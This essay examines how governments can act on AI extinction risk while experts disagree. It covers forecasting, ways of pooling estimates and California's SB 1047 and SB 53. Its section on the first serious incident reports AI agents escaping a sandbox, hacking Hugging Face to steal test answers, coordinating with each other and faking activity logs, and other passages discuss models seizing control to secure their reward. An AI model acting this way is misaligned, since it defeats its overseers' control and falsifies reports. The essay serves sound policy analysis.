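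Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record of predicting elections needn't tell a government whom to believe about extinction, because the skill may not carry over. They also doubt that anyone can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine a forecaster F who always reports the true probability of an event, and a forecaster G who does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. G overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, yet the two differ only on the rarest 1% of events. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, F's average advantage per forecast is roughly ε². Luck makes the scores vary so much that it would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to be 95% sure of F scoring better than G. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

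Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. Only a thousand or so of those would concern events rarer than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling the bias "simply empirically undetectable". Their point about the reference class still holds, because a thousand good forecasts about floods and coups wouldn't show that someone can forecast extinction.

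They also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high guesses, because a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

The best reply is that unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a projection from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe existing systems rather than the future ones people fear. If Hinton's 10% can't be defended, neither can Ng's one in 10 million, and a government that leaves AI alone because it considers the danger negligible is also relying on a number it can't justify.

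Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might have reasons to guess too low, but set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle helps decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't reduce the danger. By the same principle, people who never agreed to bear the risk could ask AI companies to justify imposing it on them. A reader commenting under the essay also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk if it is so hard to estimate.

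Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that uncertainty can itself support a low estimate of the risk. He supposes that a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong in turn, and that the probability of each could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Most combinations of these probabilities then multiply out to a small risk, while a few give a large one and pull up the average. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, with the true risk more likely than not below 3%. But his inputs are the kind of guesswork that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and 1.6% isn't reassuring, since no government would license an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

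Other critics defend the use of probabilities. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and can apply to any event. This criticism is partly misdirected, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for unique events in principle and object to governments acting on these particular estimates. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, addresses their objection more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that such forecasts can be useful for policy.

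One can also argue for precautions without putting a number on the risk. Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, told Fortune (2026) that the odds were "not zero". Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagreed with the 2023 statement but praised its bluntness.

### What acting early can cost

Legislators who act early may write rules for the wrong hazard. If LeCun is right that the next generation of AI will learn from video and sensors, safety tests designed for chatbots could miss its dangers. SB 1047's adjustable computing threshold partly addressed this problem, but only the legislature could have changed the bill's list of harms.

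Early rules could also damage open research. LeCun said in 2023 that it would be a mistake to keep AI research "under lock and key". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Narayanan and Kapoor cite limits on open models as an example of a policy that burdens some people more than others, and say those people are owed a particularly good explanation. Bengio's point that a released model cannot be recalled weighs against this argument, since a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. By then, however, a few companies may dominate the market.

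Talk of extinction may itself do harm. LeCun said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor emeritus and a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that such discussion becomes "very, very harmful" when it dominates public debate. He attributed much of the alarm to naive 25-year-olds who do no engineering, a description that does not fit Hinton or Bengio. A frightening claim can be true, so the distress is a reason to speak carefully but not evidence about how likely extinction is.

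Critics such as Lofgren fear that concern about future catastrophe will distract governments from the harm AI does now. This could happen in a legislature with little time, but it didn't obviously happen in California, given the other AI bills Newsom signed that month.

### Advice to the Senate in 2023

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, advised the US Senate on similar grounds in December 2023, when its analyst Hodan Omaar spoke at a forum on "doomsday scenarios". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did not, and she thought it would have been misguided to halt the research just in case.

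The comparison between AI and a collider is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that theory can sometimes give a reliable estimate for physical systems, and a collider is one. They deny that anyone has such a theory for AI, so a government can't justify the same confidence about AI that physicists had about the collider.

Omaar told senators that they couldn't know which experts were right but would still have to contend with the risk. She doubted that an international scientific panel would help, because it would have so little research to draw on that it might reach only a "brittle consensus". Instead, she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, watch for anyone who built it and prepare a response.

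This proposal treats the disagreement as uncertainty and, unlike many calls for more study, includes a trigger. An agreed test would have been useful in November 2026, when people were arguing about what the Riemann proof meant. But companies could have declined to take part, and the test would have raised an alarm only after someone had built AGI, which may be too late if the danger comes during development. A model could also help someone carry out a cyberattack long before it qualified as AGI.

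### What would change their minds

When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor said they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority if they accepted that forecast in its ordinary sense. They rejected that reading because the question defined intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They wanted forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending, and studies of how people work with AI. The Riemann proof goes far beyond any exam, but it isn't the kind of evidence they wanted.

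Policymakers who wait for a better forecast assume that it will arrive before the event. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on AI risk, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One miss doesn't discredit forecasting, but the predicted date was nine years too late, and the forecast concerned the kind of milestone that Narayanan and Kapoor consider easier to predict.

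LeCun has been less specific. By his own arguments, a language model that could plan reliably in the physical world or a sudden leap in many fields at once would be evidence against his views. But both would be evidence about how capable AI is, and he doesn't appear to have said what would convince him that it is dangerous. If AMI Labs built a robot that could do a ten-year-old's chores, he would presumably call it a success. An official who relies on his advice should therefore ask him now which failure of the guardrails would lead him to recommend restrictions.

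## The case for acting while leading scientists disagree

Hinton agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody knows how to work out the odds of extinction from AI, but he thinks governments should act anyway. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance within a decade is "not unreasonable". According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), he said that no one could make a sound estimate, because people have never dealt with a technology that may soon be cleverer than they are, but that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

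Those statements seem to conflict, since someone who can't estimate a number has no obvious basis for ruling one out. Hinton may mean that a low number needs as much justification as a high one. But that objection applies equally to 99%, and it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 3% or 40%.

Hinton has more or less accepted this. Constantin reports that when Jensen Huang of Nvidia called Hinton's usual range of 10% to 20% "not grounded on science", Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison also works when experts disagree. If one mechanic thought the brakes might fail and an equally good one thought they were fine, most passengers would wait for the next bus. But they would lose little by waiting, and they might board anyway if they were on the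 way to a hospital. The argument therefore depends on how much is lost by being cautious, as the professors' argument for SB 1047 did.

### What Bengio told the Senate

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, made a fuller case to the same Senate forum that Omaar addressed. He conceded that the timing and plausibility of a catastrophe were uncertain, and that nobody can be very confident about dangers researchers haven't reproduced in a laboratory. He still thought officials should act, because the consequences "could be drastic".

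He gave several reasons for thinking the possibility was real. Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, but they can't check which goals it ends up with. A capable enough system might pursue the reward itself and take control from its operators to secure it. Someone might deliberately instruct a powerful system to put its own survival first. Or people might lose control gradually, as competing organisations hand more decisions to AI because checking its work is slow and expensive.

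Bengio also pointed out that all three Turing Award winners, LeCun included, expected AGI within a few years to a few decades. Safety methods and the rules to enforce them take years to develop, so a government that waits for the scientists to agree may have too little time left. This part of the argument depends on LeCun being right about the timetable, whether or not he is right about the danger.

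His main recommendation was that governments treat a potentially dangerous model as unsafe until its developer showed otherwise, as they do with new drugs. He also wanted regulators to have an off-switch. Some people said a developer could simply unplug a misbehaving system, but he replied that the developer might be unscrupulous or earning too much from it to do so. Under his rule, a model would stay off the market while its safety was in dispute, whereas in most industries a product could be sold despite such a dispute.

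The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug company can test a medicine on several thousand patients and count the side effects, while nobody has an equivalent trial for loss of control. A strict demand for proof could therefore amount to a ban. In his 2026 speech to the Security Council, Bengio said developers should demonstrate safety to independent experts, but those experts might disagree too. A panel led by LeCun and a panel led by Hinton might reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Bengio also proposed compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would have to put a price on the danger and would lose money if they set it too low. That might help with cyberattacks and industrial accidents, but it can't work for extinction because insurers would never have to pay a claim.

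Bengio's reasons have become more concrete since 2023. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, he offers hypotheses about the summer's incidents. He suggests that training by trial and error produces systems that search for whatever actions best achieve their goals, and that larger models trained for longer search better. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so he expects misbehaviour to grow more severe as AI becomes more capable, unless developers change how they train it. LeCun blames the same incidents on badly designed test environments. If he is right, better containment should largely end such incidents even as models improve, whereas Bengio's explanation implies that they should keep recurring in new forms. A government that wanted a trigger for stricter rules could specify now that they take effect if incidents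 keep recurring despite better containment.

### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, see the disagreement itself as a warning. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book, they write that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine works. They estimate that roughly all the scientists on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. The three Turing Award winners are split two to one over the risk from AI.

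Soares and Yudkowsky admit that a scientific field is usually safe while it is immature. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because nobody can build one without understanding it in detail. But AI companies "grow" their systems through training, and can make them more capable without knowing how they work inside. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about the principles behind them.

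Soares and Yudkowsky make a good point about training, although the OthelloGPT research shows that scientists can read some of what happens inside a model. The Manhattan Project comparison is weaker, because a nuclear war does its damage with weapons that work as designed. Its closest counterpart in AI is deliberate misuse, while the Turing winners disagree mostly about loss of control. Soares and Yudkowsky also complain that some eminent scientists dismiss the danger without offering much of a counterargument, but LeCun gives specific technical reasons, even if they may be wrong.

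We would expect scientists in an immature field to disagree whether or not AI is dangerous, so their disagreement can't show that it is. Soares and Yudkowsky grant this and tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves. Most ministers can't do that, and for them the disagreement matters because they can no longer ignore the risk on the reasonable grounds that every leading expert calls it negligible. The disagreement should raise a minister's estimate of the risk if she had assumed that AI was an ordinary product, and lower it if she had believed Hinton.

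### Combining the estimates

A minister may need a numerical estimate of the risk, if only to compare precautions. In one structured debate, the median estimate of existential risk was 0.12% in the sceptical group and 20% in the worried group. The illustrative calculation below uses these figures for the two camps, and its other figures are assumptions chosen to make the steps easy to follow.

The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to average them, which gives about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. Converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), gives about 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the worried camp. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

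The results differ by a factor of six because the plain average depends on the differences between the estimates, while the geometric mean depends on their ratios. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to Ng's one in 10 million, the plain average would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to about 0.016%.

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 forecasters had answered, and found the geometric mean more accurate than the plain average or the median. A later check on roughly 850 settled Metaculus questions gave a similar result. The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. If everyone agrees that an incident doubles the odds of disaster, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the plain average would rise by a factor of only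 1.8. But, as with individual forecasters, success on geopolitical questions may not carry over to questions about extinction.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the plain average. It describes someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and can't tell which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be the one, 5.5% is correct, just as a coin toss between a 10% lottery and a 1% lottery gives a 5.5% chance of winning. The geometric mean makes more sense when each expert has a different part of the evidence.

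The split among AI scientists looks more like the coin toss. Hinton and LeCun worked on the same technology for decades and know each other's arguments, so neither is likely to be missing many facts that the other has. They disagree about how AI works and where it is going. That favours the plain average, though not conclusively, since both could be wrong and the truth could lie between their views.

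An official who averages scientists' estimates may also unknowingly count one person's opinion twice. Soares and Yudkowsky report that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of the odds is above 50%, far higher than the figures he usually gives. He has presumably lowered his public figures to allow for colleagues who disagree with him. If so, averaging his 10% with LeCun's much lower estimate gives LeCun's opinion extra weight. The official should ask each scientist for the estimate they would give if they ignored their colleagues' views.

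In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would rather not reduce each expert's view to one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which he calls the "belief" in a star, and at most four in six, which he calls the "plausibility". Someone who had to name a single probability might say one in three, based on the faces already seen. With AI, most of the relevant evidence is still missing.

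Lohn then shows that the same estimate can hide very different opinions. One expert who says 25% might have no doubts about the evidence and think it points 25% towards catastrophe and 75% away. Another might have hardly any evidence, with 0.1% pointing towards catastrophe, 0.3% pointing away and the rest unknown. That expert would also say 25%, because a quarter of the available evidence points towards catastrophe. Lohn suggests that officials ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one.

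Those questions would help show what the camps disagree about, but they wouldn't settle what officials should do. The second expert assigns catastrophe a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. An official who acts only on belief would do almost nothing about AI, and one who acts on plausibility would restrict almost everything, so officials still have to choose a decision rule.

### Acting now or waiting

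Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of a 1,000-unit loss by a tenth. If the probability of that loss is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × p × 1,000, or 100p units, so it is worth its cost when p is above 1%. Both of the combined figures are above 1%, so the measure is worth taking at either one, though the sceptics would reject it if they used their own estimate.

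Now suppose that the government could wait for more research, that a tenth of the risk falls within the waiting period, and that the research has a 50% chance of showing the measure to be unnecessary. Waiting then saves an expected 0.5 units, half the measure's cost of 1 unit, but gives up a tenth of the measure's benefit, or 10p.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected loss prevented | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Best choice |
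|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 0.12 | n/a | n/a | Do without the measure |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of the odds) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.17 | Wait |
| 10% (plain average) | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Act now |
| 20% (worried camp) | 20 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Act now |

The choice changes at a risk of 5%, which lies between the two combined figures. Two officials could accept the same scientists' estimates and agree about every cost, yet disagree about whether to wait because they combined the estimates differently. One would treat the scientists' disagreement as uncertainty and the other would treat it as a reason to hedge, and neither would be making an obvious mistake.

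However, an official may be inconsistent if she waits to find out which camp is right while using 1.7% as the overall risk. If she considers the camps equally likely to be right, she believes there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%. Her overall estimate should then be about 10%, and at that level she should act now. If the overall risk were 1.7% and there were a 50% chance of learning that it was negligible, the risk in the remaining cases could be only about 3.4%, which neither camp believes. To justify waiting to learn which camp is right, she would have to think the worried camp less than about 31% likely to be right.

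The answer also depends on how soon the danger might arrive. According to 凤凰网科技, Hinton told the BBC that he once expected it in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps 10 or fewer. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, waiting stops being worthwhile after about six months at the 10% figure and about three years at the 1.7% figure. If it is spread over forty years, those limits become about two years and twelve years. A two-year inquiry, normal for a government, was therefore easier to defend under Hinton's old timetable than under his new one.

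The 50% chance of a useful answer is probably too high, since years of argument and a summer of serious incidents haven't brought Hinton and LeCun closer together. At the 1.7% figure, waiting is no longer worthwhile once that chance falls below about 17%. Officials who want to wait should therefore be able to name the research they are waiting for.

The calculation also assumes that companies keep building more powerful AI while the government waits. Under Bengio's burden of proof, developers would have to wait instead. That would remove much of the risk during the inquiry, but it would also delay any benefits from the new models, and the example does not include the loss from that delay.

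### Extreme stakes, stacked panels and risky precautions

Critics of this reasoning worry that a large enough loss can justify any measure. If the loss in the example were 100 million units, the measure would be worth its cost even at Ng's probability of one in 10 million. A government can't follow that reasoning, because people can invent disasters faster than it can pay for precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, for example.

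Bengio is vulnerable to this criticism. In October 2026 he wrote that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Governments can't use that as a rule, because every option, including his own project to build safer AI, carries some risk. In his Senate statement, which was more careful, he asked developers to show that a system was "sufficiently safe" and accepted that nobody may ever be able to guarantee safety perfectly.

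The case for precaution doesn't depend on stakes that large, however. A loss of 1,000 units against a cost of 1 corresponds to spending $1 billion to guard against $1 trillion of damage, which is far less than the damage from extinction by any reckoning. The probabilities, 1.7% and 10%, aren't tiny either. Both ways of combining the estimates favour waiting if the loss is below about 500 units and acting now if it is above about 2,900. An official who puts the loss from extinction well above 2,900 units can ignore the argument over averages, but only if she trusts the camps' estimates.

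That trust is hard to justify if someone has chosen the experts to get a particular answer. Suppose a minister appoints a panel of ten people, each of whom holds one of the two camps' views. The measure needs four worried members to pass if she uses the geometric mean, but only one if she uses the plain average. Even on a panel of a hundred, a single member who was certain of extinction could carry the measure against 99 sceptics under the plain average. With the geometric mean, a member who answered zero would cancel everyone else's concern, provided nobody else answered 100%. Capping extreme answers helps against such tactics but not against a one-sided panel. A government would do better to fix the membership and the method before it hears any estimates, and then publish how the result would change under another method.

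Precautions can also create dangers. The best-known version of this objection is Trump's worry, reported by Constantin, about losing to China. If only careful countries slow down, careless ones may end up with the most powerful systems. Bengio raised a related problem in his Senate statement. He wanted regulators to decide whether companies could release powerful models openly, but admitted that a single closed system far ahead of the others would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if it went wrong. He proposed several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one system went out of control, the others could help defend against it. This might work, but it would also create more places where someone could build a dangerous model.

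The example can include this kind of harm. If the measure adds a 0.1% chance of an equally large loss, its expected cost rises from 1 unit to 2, and it is worth adopting only if the original risk is above 2%. It would then not be worth adopting at 1.7%, but it easily would be at 10%. How much danger a precaution adds depends on what it requires. A rule requiring companies to register large models or report accidents would hardly slow anyone down. A national ban on training large models might, and its supporters would need to explain what happens if other countries continue. Hinton thinks countries will eventually cooperate because none of them wants AI to replace humanity, but he isn't sure they will do so in time.

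## Laws that require disclosure and evidence when experts are divided

One low-burden way to hedge is an evidence mandate, a law that requires AI developers to disclose, test or report so that later decisions rest on better information. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted one. Supporters think that when experts are divided, lawmakers should first pass rules that produce evidence, and restrict developers only if that evidence justifies it.

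### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and Ion Stoica, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted a high standard of evidence for the risks used to justify any "highly committal" policy. They proposed classifying the risks, studying how much danger AI adds beyond that of older technology, classifying the possible policies, and planning which policies would suit which future conditions.

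Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found these steps easy to agree with but too vague to tell when they were complete. An existing database of AI risks had arguably covered the first step before the seventeen proposed it. Casper and his co-authors worried that governments could use such a programme to delay action, as the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had once used calls for more research.

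Their main objection to waiting for evidence is that AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. There is also no record of a new kind of accident until one happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

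Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules reduce that ignorance.

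SB 1047 contained both substantive and procedural rules. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and it required test records, audits and incident reports. Newsom's demand for more evidence was a reasonable objection to the ban, but it was also a reason to keep the other requirements, since they would have produced evidence.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of process rules "practically negligible", which seems right for registering a large model but less so for commissioning an outside audit of one. A government can also collect reports for years and feel that it has acted. Casper and colleagues address the opposite worry, that disclosure leads to ever stricter rules, by pointing out that this would happen only if people found the information persuasive.

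They also criticise five of the seventeen, including Li and Stoica, for not disclosing their ties to AI companies. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but it doesn't refute it. The two groups disagreed less than the argument suggests, because the seventeen had also called for incident reporting and a registry, though without specifying what regulators should do about them. In 2025 the journal *Science* published a version of the seventeen's proposal with three additional authors, according to the reference list of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Two of the three, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, were leading a working group with Li to advise California.

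### California's working group

Newsom asked for that advice when he vetoed SB 1047. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes was a dean at Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al.), published on 17 June 2025, set out the group's conclusions. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for the veto, was a senior adviser. The draft's reviewers included Stoica, who was listed first on that letter, Narayanan, and two supporters of the bill, Bengio and Lessig. Reviewers don't necessarily endorse what they review, but few other documents in this dispute drew on both camps.

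The group took no position on any particular bill. It acknowledged that experts "disagree on the probability of these risks" and sorted the risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, biased outputs and privacy violations had clearly happened. The evidence for large-scale hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was incomplete but growing, and forecasts by experts who looked at it ranged from within months to decades away.

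Bommasani and colleagues gave several reasons for acting before experts agreed. Evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as past harm, and people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. Early choices are also hard to reverse. Researchers knew about the internet's security flaws long before 1988, when a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected computers, but governments dealt with incidents one at a time and the flaws remained. The group said it didn't know whether the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, but if they are, inaction would be extremely harmful.

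One of the group's comparisons, to the Stern Review, requires more knowledge than anyone has about AI. That British study put the cost of cutting greenhouse-gas emissions at about 1% of world output a year and the cost of failing to do so at 5% to 20%. Economists could estimate those costs because climate scientists had a working theory of how emissions warm the planet, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI.

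The group recommended that California make companies more open about their safety practices, protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and set up a system for reporting harmful incidents. Developers had averaged 31% on an index of how much they disclosed about reducing risks. The group also wanted outsiders to check companies' claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

Newsom had asked for a "trajectory analysis" in 2024, but the group did not really produce one. It reported that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each. It also found that the evidence of danger had grown even between its March draft and its June report. In May, for example, Anthropic had added safeguards against weapons misuse to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Newsom signed a safety law three months after the report, though nobody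 had told him how much danger lay ahead.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener drew on the group's recommendations when he wrote the new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law would build public trust while encouraging innovation.

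The law covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its strictest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The main duties, from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are these:

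- Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they then do, how they use outside assessors and how they protect the model from theft.
- All covered developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments and of any part outsiders played.
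- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
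- No covered developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The law also protects some whistleblowers and revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been at least $10 million for any newly trained model the bill covered.

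SB 53 requires neither a shutdown capability nor an independent audit. The legislature copied several of the working group's principles into the law's opening findings, but it removed third-party evaluations from one of them. The group had listed these evaluations, along with whistleblower protections and public information, as the key instruments of transparency. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

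Without audits, the only ways to find out that a company has broken its own framework are journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). But late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects, Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

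Others think the law's modesty is its main virtue. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for leaving room to experiment while producing information for better rules later. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating" transparency, although Singer was a lead writer of the report behind the law. Stuart Russell also supported the law, in the Office of Senator Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The law seems to be a good hedge, since people who want very different things from AI policy can accept it.

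Casper and colleagues offer a stricter test, a list of 15 goals for laws meant to produce evidence. By a rough count, SB 53 meets six. It requires at least some developers to describe their models' uses, assess risks, publish safety plans, document security and report incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. It partly meets two more, on outside assessments and public access to documents. It doesn't require developers to register their models, disclose their computing power or document how they would shut a model down.

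### The first serious incident

The first large test of SB 53 came in July 2026, seven months after the law took effect. OpenAI had given its models hacking problems in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and had turned off the filters that normally block risky requests. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board, which they used to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack.

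Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already explained why it might not. Of the four kinds of incident in the law, three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and also shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the increased risk would be the hardest condition to meet, since the hack caused little financial damage and no injuries.

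They also point out that a state often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until it has the details, which the report is supposed to provide. Later events support this point. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case that the models deceived their developer, though the state could still have found that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased.

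A report under SB 53 might not have been very informative anyway, since it needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a note of whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer, many of them from Casper, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and how much effort it took to stop them. The answers are directly relevant to LeCun and Bengio's disagreement over what caused the summer's incidents. A flimsy sandbox would support LeCun's explanation, while Bengio would have more reason to blame the models' training if the sandbox was strong and they had no unusual pressure to cheat.

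OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also had to agree not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked. As a result, they couldn't answer some of the most important questions.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can check how officials would have applied a bill that never became law. But the bill's yearly audits would have let outside investigators in without an invitation. Lofgren and Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said afterward that they had no regrets, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

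Companies have published some safety frameworks under SB 53, including one that Anthropic released in December 2025. No incident reports have been made public, and none will be, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymous, aggregated figures every year from January 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Most of what people know about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta comes from company announcements or journalists.

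After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Constantin reported this on 24 August, a week before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and ten others, 2026) still listed better incident reporting among the things California needed to do. Cuéllar had by then moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates, but he did his work on the study before the move.

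### New York and the European Union

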